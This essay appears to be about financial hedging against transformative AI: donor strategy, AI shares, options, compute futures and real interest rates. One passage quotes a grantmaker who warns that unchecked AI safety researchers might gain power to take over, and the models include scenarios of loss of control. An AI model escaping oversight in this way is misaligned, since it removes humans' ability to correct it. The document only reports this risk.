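The switch between hedging and leveraging can depend on γ alone. Say the good a donor achieves depends on wealth W relative to the size of the problem b, so that twice the problem needs twice the money for the same result. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

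b^(γ−1) × W^(−γ)

A larger problem makes a dollar more valuable if γ is above 1, so the donor should hedge, and less valuable if γ is below 1, so the donor should leverage. When the problem doubles, a dollar becomes worth twice as much if γ is 2, as under the proportional rule, but 29% less if γ is 0.5.

When a problem is larger, each dollar achieves less, but the same budget also leaves more urgent needs unmet. The second effect is stronger when the value of money falls quickly as funding grows (a high γ). Many people in effective altruism assume a γ of about 1 for donations, which in this version gives no reason to favour either strategy.

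All four models are thought experiments. No one has measured how the value of safety grants changes with the pace of AI, and *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues that forecasting this is the main task for anyone who wants to invest this way.

### Buying computing power for safety work

Today, a donor who wants more safety research usually has to find more researchers. If AI systems could do the research, a donor could buy it by renting the computing power to run them. Money might then be most valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research and improves very quickly. This is a new argument for hedging, because the owners of AI assets would probably be rich then.

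AI companies already plan to use AI in this way. Ajeya Cotra, who led safety grantmaking at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on the AIs themselves. She said that checking everything the AIs produce slows the work down, but that leaving it unchecked may give them the power to take over. Computing power is therefore useful for safety only if researchers can trust the work the AIs do with it.

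Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 conversation between the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, presents the case for waiting. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect an investment to grow 10- to 100-fold. They also argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers would remove the hiring problems that make charities hard to expand and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find remarkable bargains. Donors could direct AI workers to research defences against biological weapons, computer security or the inner workings of AI systems.

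But money may be hard to turn into useful computing power. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* reports that safety researchers outside AI companies don't feel very short of computing power, while those inside say they get a lot of value from having plenty. The outsiders may not have imagined what they could do with more. They would also need the infrastructure to use it, which takes time to build. By the middle of a takeoff, AI companies might already have reserved the chips that a donor would want to buy.

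What a donor's money can achieve also depends on prices. The same essay predicts that safety researchers will become more expensive to hire as AI companies' valuations rise and push up their employees' pay. The rent on chips could also climb as AI developers bid for them. If it rose fivefold, a donor holding cash could buy only a fifth as much computing power as before, while a donor whose AI shares had also risen fivefold could buy the same amount.

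Suppose a dollar spent on computing power during a takeoff would do five times as much good as a dollar granted today, but a donor has only a 25% chance of being able to buy and use that computing power. If the dollar is otherwise wasted, its expected value is 1.25 times that of a dollar granted today. With a 15% chance, it would be 0.75 times. The case for hedging therefore depends on preparation donors could begin now, such as making agreements with chip owners or paying someone to build the systems safety researchers would need.

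MacAskill worries that good philanthropy might depend on learning from real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour could speed up much. If so, a sudden, large increase in giving during a takeoff would fund a lot of poor work. A donor who shares this worry could make some trial grants early while saving most of the money.

### When other donors are rich too

A dollar's value also depends on how much other money is available for the same projects. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argues that future donors who believe in transformative AI already own AI assets. Total philanthropic funding would then grow faster than the returns on AI investments, partly because some of these donors have wealth they cannot yet sell. Manifund thinks a large donor should give away 30–50% of today's philanthropic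 budget by the end of 2029, whereas MacAskill's draft had suggested about 5%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argues that donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible. By the time their investments pay off, he expects that either humanity will have already lost or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In both cases, the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed.

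The disagreement is mostly about the period between these two outcomes. MacAskill's plan depends on a period when AI can do valuable safety work, the result is still uncertain and donors can act. Money saved for that period could be very useful if it lasts several years, but if it lasts a few weeks, Mowshowitz is right about most of that money. Even in a longer period, the money would not help much if large donors had already funded every good opportunity.

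To allow for other donors, an investor has to look at the total portfolio, meaning all the wealth that donors will devote to the same cause. If 60% of it is in AI assets, and these triple in value while everything else stays the same, the total becomes 2.2 times as large. If γ is 1, the value of a dollar falls by the same factor, so AI shares are a hedge only if fast AI progress makes safety work more than 2.2 times as useful. If γ is 2, the threshold rises to nearly five times.

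This applies to small donors too, because everyone else's gains reduce the value of a small donor's dollar. *When to diversify?* therefore advises most donors to hold assets that move as little as possible with the total portfolio. According to the paper, the largest effect of mission correlation is probably the harm from holding what other donors already hold. Its main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 wiped out a large part of the funding that effective altruists had expected. If 30% of a total portfolio is in one company and the company loses 90% of its value, the total falls by 27%. A dollar held elsewhere is then worth 1.4 times as much if γ is 1 and 1.9 times as much if γ is 2.

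### Could safety funding disappear when it is needed most?

Many safety donors now hold much of their wealth in AI companies and their suppliers. The effective altruism post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that this leaves them rich if AI goes smoothly and poor if it goes badly. A serious accident or a loss of control could destroy the value of AI shares just when safety organisations urgently needed money.

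The post also gives the obvious reply, which is that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected, and safety work would then be less urgent. The post calls this doubtful, given how fast the technology is advancing. But even if the reply is right about most crashes, a donor must also consider the rare ones in which money would be exceptionally valuable. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

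| Future | Probability | Value of a dollar | Chance that AI shares crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 25% | 0.5 | 80% |
| AI becomes dangerous but disaster is avoidable | 10% | 10 | 30% |
| AI goes smoothly | 65% | 1 | 10% |

Disappointment causes about two-thirds of the crashes in this example, which is consistent with the reply. On average, a dollar is worth about 1.6 if AI shares crash and 1.9 if they don't, so AI shares are a weak hedge. But if the chance of a crash in the dangerous future is 40% instead of 30%, a dollar is worth about 1.9 on average if AI shares crash and 1.7 if they don't. AI shares are then the wrong asset for this donor, even though disappointment still causes most crashes.

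The sign therefore depends on how AI shares would behave while a disaster was approaching but still avoidable, which no historical data can settle. They might rise sharply because AI systems were so capable, or collapse because governments had shut the systems down.

A crash in AI shares can hurt donors even if it has nothing to do with danger from AI. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, points out that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. If AI valuations crashed, most effective altruist funding would fall at once, and a donated dollar would be worth most then because so few people would have money to give. Lewars advises large donors and has global health and new charities in mind as well as AI. A malaria charity that lost its main funder would need money just as badly if the crash came from disappointing AI products, even if AI safety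 work became less urgent as a result.

### Questions that fix the sign

Before buying AI shares as a hedge, a donor should first ask what the money would pay for in each future. The answer has to be more specific than "AI safety", because projects within that field differ in when they can best use money. Training new researchers takes years to have an effect, so a dollar spent on it may do more good if AI progress is slow. Money for computing power may be most useful if progress is fast. A donor who intends to support whichever cause looks best at the time will have trouble finding an asset that reliably rises in the futures where a dollar does more good.

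The donor next has to estimate how much more good that spending would do if AI advanced quickly, how likely they are to be able to spend in time, and how much richer the cause's other donors would be. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the growth in other donors' funding raised to the power γ gives a rough value for a dollar with fast progress relative to one with slow progress. Suppose a foundation thinks its work would be three times as useful with fast progress, sees an 80% chance of spending the money in time, and expects total funding to be 2.2 times as large as with slow progress. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth about 1.1 times as much in the fast future, which gives the foundation little reason to hedge. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth half as much, and the foundation should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor would.

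Even in the fast future, AI shares might not be high when the foundation needs to sell. If regulation or an accident could have caused their price to collapse by then, the foundation should split the fast future into one case where the shares are high and one where they have collapsed, and value a dollar separately in each.

Donors to other causes may have a stronger reason to hedge against AI than safety donors do. Hillebrandt suggests that the International Monetary Fund, whose aims include high employment, could hold more technology shares in case technology destroys jobs. A charity that retrains displaced workers has a similar reason to hedge. If fast progress would also make its work three times as useful but its other funders only 20% richer, and it has the same 80% chance of spending in time, a dollar is worth twice as much in the fast future with a γ of 1, and about 1.7 times as much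 with a γ of 2.

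## Which assets pay in the intended futures

A clerk who fears displacement and a donor who expects to buy computing power in a hurry both need assets that gain in one particular future. Most assets exist for other reasons, so both investors have to ask four questions about any candidate:

1. Does it rise in the intended future?
2. Does it pay before the owner needs the money?
3. Will the issuer and the courts honour it?
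4. Can the investor buy enough of it at a bearable cost?

The risk that an owner can't collect a gain can offset the gain's size. Suppose a share would rise to five times its purchase price in the intended future, but its owner estimates a 50% chance of selling in time and an 80% chance that the courts would uphold the claim. Its average payoff in that future is 5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or two dollars per dollar invested. An asset that reliably doubles has the same average payoff and suits a cautious investor better, because the share has a 60% chance of paying nothing.

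| Asset | If AI advances quickly | Access to the money | Who must honour it | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud shares | Likely to gain, but can fall sharply | Any trading day | The company and its home state | Very large, cheap |
| Shares of AI developers | Possibly enormous gains | Slow while the company is private | The same, with a higher risk of nationalisation | Hard to buy before a flotation |
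| Long-dated call options | Nothing below a set price, large gains above it | Any trading day before expiry | A clearing house | Large for big companies, expensive |
| AI funds that borrow | Magnified gains and losses | On dates the fund sets | The manager and its lenders | High fees |
| Land | Uncertain | Months | Courts and tax authorities | Very large, costly to trade |
| Energy shares | May gain for a while | Any trading day | The company and its regulators | Large, cheap |
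| Prediction-market contracts on chip rents | A fixed payout | On a set date, or earlier if someone will buy | The exchange and an index provider | Tiny |
| Futures on chip rents | Gain if rents beat the agreed price | Daily | A clearing house and an index provider | American launches delayed in late 2026 |

A short position in long-term government bonds is another candidate, because it profits if expectations of rapid growth push up interest rates.

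### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

The correlation of 0.3 quoted earlier, between a simple basket of AI shares and AI progress, rests on measurements from 2022. Few listed companies did only AI work then, so the analysis first tested how well share prices follow the fortunes of industries in general, comparing revenue growth with share returns in 66 American industries over about 40 years. The average correlation, with larger industries counting for more, was 0.21. Subtracting the movements of the whole market reduced it to 0.04. Almost all of the link came from good and bad years for business in general, which an ordinary index fund would also have followed.

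The same analysis then compared an index of chip-maker shares with three yearly measures of progress in AI.

| Measure of progress | Chip shares | S&P 500 | Chip shares minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Growth in computing power used for training, 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Growth in the number of model parameters, 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

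The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had correlations close to those of chip shares on two of the three measures. The last column shows a portfolio that buys chip shares and sells the S&P 500 short. Its correlations are similar, so chip shares may have carried some information that the index did not.

This is only a hint, because each comparison uses about 9 to 14 yearly observations. With ten observations, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. The measures are also crude, since a model can gain parameters or score higher on benchmarks without coming much closer to replacing workers.

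These numbers may also understate how well AI shares work as a hedge, because share prices move when investors change their expectations. If investors learn this year that AI will be far better in two years, share prices jump now and benchmark scores jump later. A year-by-year comparison could then show no correlation even if the shares had been an excellent hedge.

There have been some striking episodes since then, but too few to estimate a new correlation reliably. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth nearly four times as much by August 2026 as at the end of 2023. There is also evidence that better models increase demand for chips, which is the mechanism a hedger relies on. The investor Tunguz found that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of spring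 2026, and that the rent had jumped with or after every major model release since September 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links a 40% rise in rents for the older H100 to surging demand for AI models.

In July 2026, by contrast, the largest memory and chip shares fell by around 50%, according to a note from the trading firm Jane Street that Armani describes. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, attribute the sell-off to worries about huge capital spending and higher borrowing costs. Chip rents also fell from their peak, but renting a B200 still cost $6.17 an hour in mid-August, well above its April price. A donor who had bought chip shares to pay for computing power, and who had to sell at the end of July, would have lost much of the hedge's value while computing power was still expensive.

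### How a company can lose while AI advances

Basis risk is the risk that a hedge does not move with what it is meant to hedge. The July sell-off is an example that affected most AI shares at once. Diversification helps more with causes that affect single companies.

Competition is the most obvious reason the shares might not pay off. Educating Silicon makes an extreme prediction, that very advanced AI would make Nvidia worthless. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so the post treats it as a kind of software company whose work an AI could do itself. Chip factories would stay scarce for longer, though their owners might have to time their sale well, before the AI built better ones. Nvidia would probably still be worth something, since it would own cash and stakes in other companies. But even a large fall would matter to a hedger, because it would happen in the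 future the shares were supposed to cover.

Customers could also receive most of the gains if several developers sell similar models and have to compete on price. SemiAnalysis reports that use of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which other companies can run on rented chips, is growing rapidly. That use raises chip rents but may earn little for the developers of rival models.

Dilution can limit shareholders' gains even when their company succeeds. Take a developer with a billion shares at $100 each, worth $100 billion. To pay for data centres, it sells another 500 million shares at the same price. If the company is later worth $200 billion, its value has doubled, but each share is worth about $133, so an early shareholder has gained only a third.

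Regulatory risk is harder to diversify away. A government that halted large training runs after an accident would reduce demand for chips, cloud services and developers' products at the same time. Owning several parts of the supply chain protects an investor when profits move from one part to another, but not when profits fall in every part.

### AI exposure inside an index fund

Many investors are already heavily exposed to AI through ordinary index funds. In South Korea, for example, two memory chip makers, SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, account for more than half of the main share index, the KOSPI. Someone who buys the index as a diversified investment in the Korean economy is, in effect, making a large bet on AI hardware. Armani reports that the index fell by a record 33% in July 2026.

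The share is harder to estimate for a fund that tracks the American or world market, because it depends on how much of a company such as Microsoft or Amazon counts as AI. Investors can work out a rough figure from the fund's published holdings. They should do this before buying anything else, since a purchase adds less AI exposure if it replaces a fund that already holds AI shares. Suppose someone has all their savings in a fund with 30% in AI shares and moves a tenth of that money to a specialised AI fund. Their AI exposure rises by seven percentage points, not ten, to 37%.

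An index fund also covers some of the basis risk. It holds many of the companies that would gain as customers if AI developers had to cut prices, and owners of the factories and power plants that an advanced AI would need. According to Educating Silicon, a broad fund would probably do reasonably well because of those physical assets, even if the winner were a private company with no link to public markets, though it would miss the winner's own gains. But the post's 2024 guess was that about half of OpenAI's value and 30% of Anthropic's would reach public markets through listed companies that owned stakes in them.

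### Why options pay in extreme futures

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. If the share never rises above that price, the owner lets the option expire and loses what they paid for it.

Suppose a share costs $100, and a three-year option to buy it at $200 costs $20. With $1,000, an investor can buy ten shares or 50 options. The table shows what each holding is worth after three years, leaving out dividends.

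| Share price after three years | Ten shares | 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $0 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $250 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $300 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $600 | $6,000 | $20,000 |

The options do better only if the share price more than doubles, to above $250, but in that case they do far better. The investor can lose no more than the purchase price, and no lender can force a sale, as can happen when investing with borrowed money. The options are therefore useful to an investor who thinks a dollar would be exceptionally valuable in the most extreme futures.

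Suppose this investor sees a 4% chance that the share will reach $600 within the three years, and otherwise expects it to stay below $200. The option's average payoff is $16, less than its $20 price. But if a dollar is worth 5 in the extreme future and 1 in the others, the option's expected benefit is 0.04 × $400 × 5, or 80, against about 23 for keeping the $20 in cash. If a household instead expects the extreme future to bring abundance, so that a dollar there is worth only 0.1, the option's expected benefit is 1.6 and cash is much better. An option pays off in only a few futures, so its owner needs to be especially sure that money would still be useful in them.

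The share also has to rise far enough before the options expire. If the share in the table only doubles in three years, the options expire worthless even though the investor was right about AI. They also expire worthless if the price is stuck at $150 for three years and reaches $600 in the fourth. Listed options on single shares last little more than three years at most, so someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s would have to buy one set after another. If each set cost 2% of their savings, four sets that expired worthless would cost nearly 8% over 12 years. Sellers also charge more for options on AI shares because those shares are volatile.

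According to Armani, Jane Street told employees that it had lost $15 billion in July. The firm held short-dated put options, which protect against a fall by giving the right to sell at a fixed price, but it said they had helped little because the decline was spread over several weeks.

### Developers' shares and specialised AI funds

Shares in AI developers give the most direct claim on the profits from advanced AI, but most people cannot buy them while the developer is private. An IPO such as Anthropic's removes that obstacle, though shareholders still face the risk that a state would take over a company that had become too powerful.

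From late November 2025 to mid-June 2026, traders could bet on the prices of Anthropic and OpenAI without owning shares. Armani describes the contracts they used as perpetual futures, which follow a price and have no expiry date. A hedger who wanted ten years of cover would still have had it for less than seven months. Perpetual futures can also be expensive to hold, because one side of the market makes regular payments to the other. On 13 July 2026, traders betting on a rise in SK Hynix were paying 297% a year, or about 0.8% of the position each day.

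Specialised funds give investors access to private companies and have experts choose the shares. The best-known example is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in 2024. It grew to $24 billion, then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

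*Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) describes how Aschenbrenner's fund owned AI infrastructure companies and had shorted software companies such as Adobe. In July, the infrastructure shares fell and the software shares rose, so the fund lost on both bets. Either bet may still turn out to be right, but the fund had borrowed heavily and its lenders wanted cash. It tried to sell private holdings, including a stake in Anthropic, and the investment firm Citadel bought the debt-financed part of its share portfolio. Shares of companies in the portfolio rose on the day the news came out, but the fund could no longer benefit from those it had sold.

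Armani puts the fund's leverage at about four to one. An investor with four dollars of shares for each dollar of their own loses everything if the shares fall by 25%, and lenders demand more cash well before that. Four of the fund's largest holdings in the spring, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each fell by more than 35% in July. Someone who owned them without debt also lost heavily, but could wait for a recovery. Borrowing to buy a hedge is dangerous even for an investor who is confident about where AI is going, since they may have to hold it through several falls of this size before it pays off.

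### Land and energy

Educating Silicon recommends owning property, citing the limited supply of land and demand from newly rich people or from the AI itself. The argument is sensible for land in general but weaker for any particular plot. In a displacement future, tenants who had lost their wages could afford less rent, and offices might stand empty. A clerk who owns a flat in a city full of clerks may see their wages and the flat's value fall together.

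Property is also slow to sell, and buying and selling it can cost several per cent of its value. Courts and land registries protect ownership well in many countries, but an owner cannot move a house abroad if the government decides to tax it heavily. Many households already have most of their wealth in a home and need no more land as a hedge.

Power plants would be valuable while an expanding AI economy was short of electricity. Educating Silicon's reasoning implies that this period might be brief, as with chip factories. Regulators also limit what many utilities can charge, so customers of those utilities would get much of the benefit of any shortage. Energy companies that investors already associate with AI offer little protection when other AI shares fall. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, was among the Situational Awareness holdings that fell sharply in July along with the memory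 makers.

### Contracts on the price of computing power

A donor who plans to rent chips for safety research could hedge the rent directly. In 2026, prediction markets began to make this possible on a very small scale. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market for AI's most precious resource*, describes a contract on the prediction market Kalshi that paid $1 if the average hourly rent of an Nvidia H200 in August was above $5, and nothing otherwise. On 6 August it cost 30 cents. A buyer could therefore get back at most 3.3 times their money, however high the rent rose, whereas a call option's payout has no such limit.

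These contracts also depend on an index provider. Under the terms of Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026*, every bet that the price will be above a given level loses if the index has no data by the expiry date. This is unlikely in an ordinary month but more likely in a crisis, when trading stops or governments requisition chips. A safety donor might be buying the contract for such a crisis.

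The bigger obstacle for now is that these markets are small. According to figures that Roberts takes from the research firm Allium, traders had exchanged $4.4 million of Kalshi's contracts on chip rents by 27 July, and $285,000 of those on its rival Polymarket. Two days before a contract settled, the rent it implied was typically still about 10% away from the final one. Contracts on chip companies' AI revenue and profit margins would come closer to measuring AI's commercial success, but only $124,000 of them had been traded by Armani's count. A foundation with millions to hedge could not buy enough contracts without pushing up the price.

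Compute futures could eventually be large enough for a donor's hedge. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out terms for futures on rent for H100 and B200 chips, with a separate contract for each of the next 36 months. Each contract covers 730 hours (about a month) of rent for one chip and settles in cash. At $2.75 an hour, roughly the H100 rent in August, one contract covers about $2,000 of rent, so a donor would need about 500 contracts to hedge $1 million. A buyer gains $730 per contract for each dollar the hourly rent ends above the agreed price. The exchange charges non-members a trading fee of $5.50 per contract, less than 0.3% of the amount covered.

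CME had planned to begin trading compute futures on 5 October, but the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission extended its review to 9 November (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for compute futures on 18 November (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026). Some fund companies have filed plans for exchange-traded funds that would hold these futures, which would make it easier for households to invest in them.

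Even a large futures market would leave plenty of basis risk. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) points out that an owner of oil can store it and sell it next year, but an unused hour of chip time is gone. Each new generation of chips also changes the value of the old ones. Markets Media (2026) cites a blogger's estimate that the benchmark chip changes about every 18 months, half the length of CME's longest contract. The rent for the same chip also varies with its location and the length of the lease. Brett Harrison, who runs Architect, replies that a hedge only has to remove enough risk to be worth its cost. Natural gas futures, for example, use a single pricing point, although buyers can draw gas at about 130 places around the United States.

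That reply is convincing for a donor who will rent chips. Suppose newer chips drive the H100 rent from $2.75 down to $1.50. The donor loses about $910 on each contract bought at $2.75, but the loss does limited harm because the research they wanted to fund is now cheaper. A clerk who bought the same contract as insurance against displacement has nothing to offset the loss, and cheaper computing power might even make displacement happen sooner.

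The clerk would like a contract that pays when AI progress itself accelerates. A bank could write one in principle, but it would charge heavily for something so unusual, and the two sides would have to agree on how to measure progress. The covariance rule limits the price worth paying. If the value of money rises in proportion to AI progress, progress varies by 20% a year, and the contract is as volatile as AI shares, at 25% a year, then even a perfect correlation with progress is worth only 5 percentage points of yearly return. The clerk would be better off in cash if the contract's expected loss were more than 5% a year.

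## What long-term interest rates say about expected AI

The price of a government bond depends on how much people want money later rather than now. If most investors expected AI either to make them rich or to kill them within 20 years, they would have little reason to lend for 30 years, so the government would have to offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate to find lenders. Long-term real rates might therefore indicate how strongly investors expect transformative AI, and someone who thinks it more likely than they do could bet that rates will rise.

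### The interest-rate equation

Suppose someone gives up a dollar of spending today and lends it for a year. They lose the value of a dollar today, which is c₀^(−γ) if c₀ is their consumption this year. Next year they get back 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate, and each is worth c₁^(−γ). Impatience reduces that benefit by a fraction δ, and there is a chance h that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. People lend more until the gain equals the loss:

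c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 − h) × average of c₁^(−γ)

Dividing both sides by c₀^(−γ) leaves the average of (c₁/c₀)^(−γ) on the right, which depends only on consumption growth. If the logarithm of c₁/c₀ follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ, this average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the logarithm of 1 + r is close to r when r is small, gives

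r ≈ δ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

With δ at 1%, γ at 2, growth of 2% and no uncertainty, the real interest rate is 5%. Adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 6%. Without that risk, growth of 5% would raise it to 11%.

Uncertainty lowers the rate because people who are unsure of their future save more. They do so because a dollar gains more value when consumption falls than it loses when consumption rises by the same proportion. In ordinary times the effect is tiny, and a σ of 2% lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points. The effect is much larger when people are unsure about a growth rate that will last for decades, because the error builds up every year. If the standard deviation of average growth over the next 30 years is 2 percentage points, the 30-year rate falls by 2.4 points.

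### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this equation to look for signs in bond markets that investors expect transformative AI. They first made the argument in a forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information). Expecting rapid growth or extinction raises real rates, whereas the two may push share prices in opposite directions. At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. Either investors saw little chance of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

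Chow and colleagues built a model with a γ of 1 to estimate how high rates should have been. In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The 30-year real rate is 2.8% when there is no prospect of such AI. The table shows how much each forecast adds to that rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
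|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's forecasts) | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The chance that AI kills everyone has little effect on the 30-year interest rate. Raising it from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to people after many years of 30% growth, and nothing if they were dead. Investors who disagree completely about whether AI is safe could therefore still expect similar interest rates.

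### Evidence from 89 countries

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues had to measure real rates, which is hard because most bonds don't adjust for inflation. They used inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a wider sample of 89 countries over about 30 years, they subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary 10-year bond yields. They also adjusted for the estimated risk of government default.

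When forecasters raised their 10-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose 0.2 to 1 percentage points, averaging about 0.5. The effect was positive in every version of the test, but growth forecasts never explained more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

Taken at face value, an average of 0.5 means that γ is about 0.5, rather than 1 or 2. Raising expected growth from 2% to 5% would then add about 1.6 points to the real rate, instead of the 6 points implied by a γ of 2. Errors in measuring expected growth probably make the estimate too low, but it is far below 1 or 2. Even with γ at 0.5, expected growth of 30% would add about 15 points. So the evidence supports using interest rates to detect expectations of explosive growth much more than expectations of a moderate boom.

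Chow and colleagues also found that higher long-term real rates came before faster growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The reply *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* objects that rates and growth both declined over the same few decades, so the many observations may show little more than two downward trends. Good investment opportunities could also have raised both rates and growth. A test of cause and effect that used news about patents was still unfinished in the 2023 draft.

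The argument has since gone through further versions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the 2026 version again links medium-term real rates to both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier researchers, many of whom used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link. Andrews and Farboodi themselves found that bond yields fell around the release of major AI models.

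### Reading a real yield of 3%

Real rates are no longer low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real yield was 3.02% on 20 August (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026) and still about 2.95% in late September.

If AI had caused the whole rise of about 1.4 points in the 30-year yield, the model behind the table would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. But 3% is very close to the 2.8% the model gives with no AI. Chow and colleagues attributed the lower rate in 2022 to factors they had left out, such as precautionary saving. If those factors have weakened since, rates could have risen to 3% without anyone changing their mind about AI. Because the model can miss the level of rates by more than a point, it cannot be used to detect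 a modest probability of transformative AI.

Inflation probably explains little of the recent rise. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February and September 2026 also appeared in inflation-linked bonds. Government debt is harder to rule out, because a government may have to offer a higher real rate to borrow more. Policy can also lower yields. When Kotok took the August figure, the US Treasury was buying back its own bonds in operations of at least $4 billion. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how much AI and fiscal policy each affect the underlying real rate.

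AI may be raising interest rates even without expectations of abundance, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and this competes with other demand for savings. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin cites a Meta bond of roughly $27 billion. A company might borrow that much because it expected good profits, even if nobody expected the whole economy to grow by 30% a year.

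In March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within the historical range. Halperin interpreted this cautiously at the time. He thinks such rates are evidence against growth of 10% or more arriving soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from them. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares the present with the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. Klein argues from that experience that real rates are now lower than a lasting AI productivity boom would make them.

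### Whose growth sets the rate?

The g in the equation is the consumption growth of the people who buy and sell bonds. In a boom that displaces workers, that growth could be negative for many savers.

Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that bond prices reflect investors' wishes roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich minority would dominate. They also argued that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The second claim is doubtful, because the owners of AI could spend their gains on more data centres or on goods that other machines make. Whether anyone else benefited would depend partly on taxes and politics.

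The first answer holds only if people can borrow against their future AI wealth. Suppose owners of AI expect their consumption to grow by 10% a year, while workers expect theirs to shrink by 2%. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, the owners won't lend for less than 21%, but the workers would accept −3%. If the owners could borrow freely, they would borrow from the workers and drive the rate up. If banks won't lend against future AI profits, the owners can only sell the bonds they already hold, and the workers' demand then has much more influence on bond prices. The 2023 paper includes a simple model of this kind, in which the person who most wants to save determines the rate.

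Maresca predicted much higher interest rates in a 2025 model of competitive saving, but has since built a model with different assumptions about who gains and who saves, in which rates fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract. In the new model, households differ from one another, AI automates most labour, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe real rate drops to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%.

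Concentrated gains could also lower rates by increasing the supply of savings. A hedge fund trader commenting on the original post pointed out that rich people save most of any extra income. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an article from the large bond investor PIMCO, adds that AI might improve expected public finances and so lower real rates over the medium term, even if growth eventually accelerates.

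Uncertainty can keep an expected boom from raising interest rates, even when nobody is sure who will lose from it. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out in a comment on the post that an extra dollar's value to its owner can't fall below zero however rich they become, but can rise without limit as they become poorer. A saver with a δ of 1% and a γ of 2 requires a real rate of 5% if they are certain that their consumption will grow by 2% a year for 30 years. A 50% chance of a boom so large that money becomes worthless to them would raise this to 7.3%. Adding a 4% chance that their consumption halves over the 30 years would bring it back to 5%.

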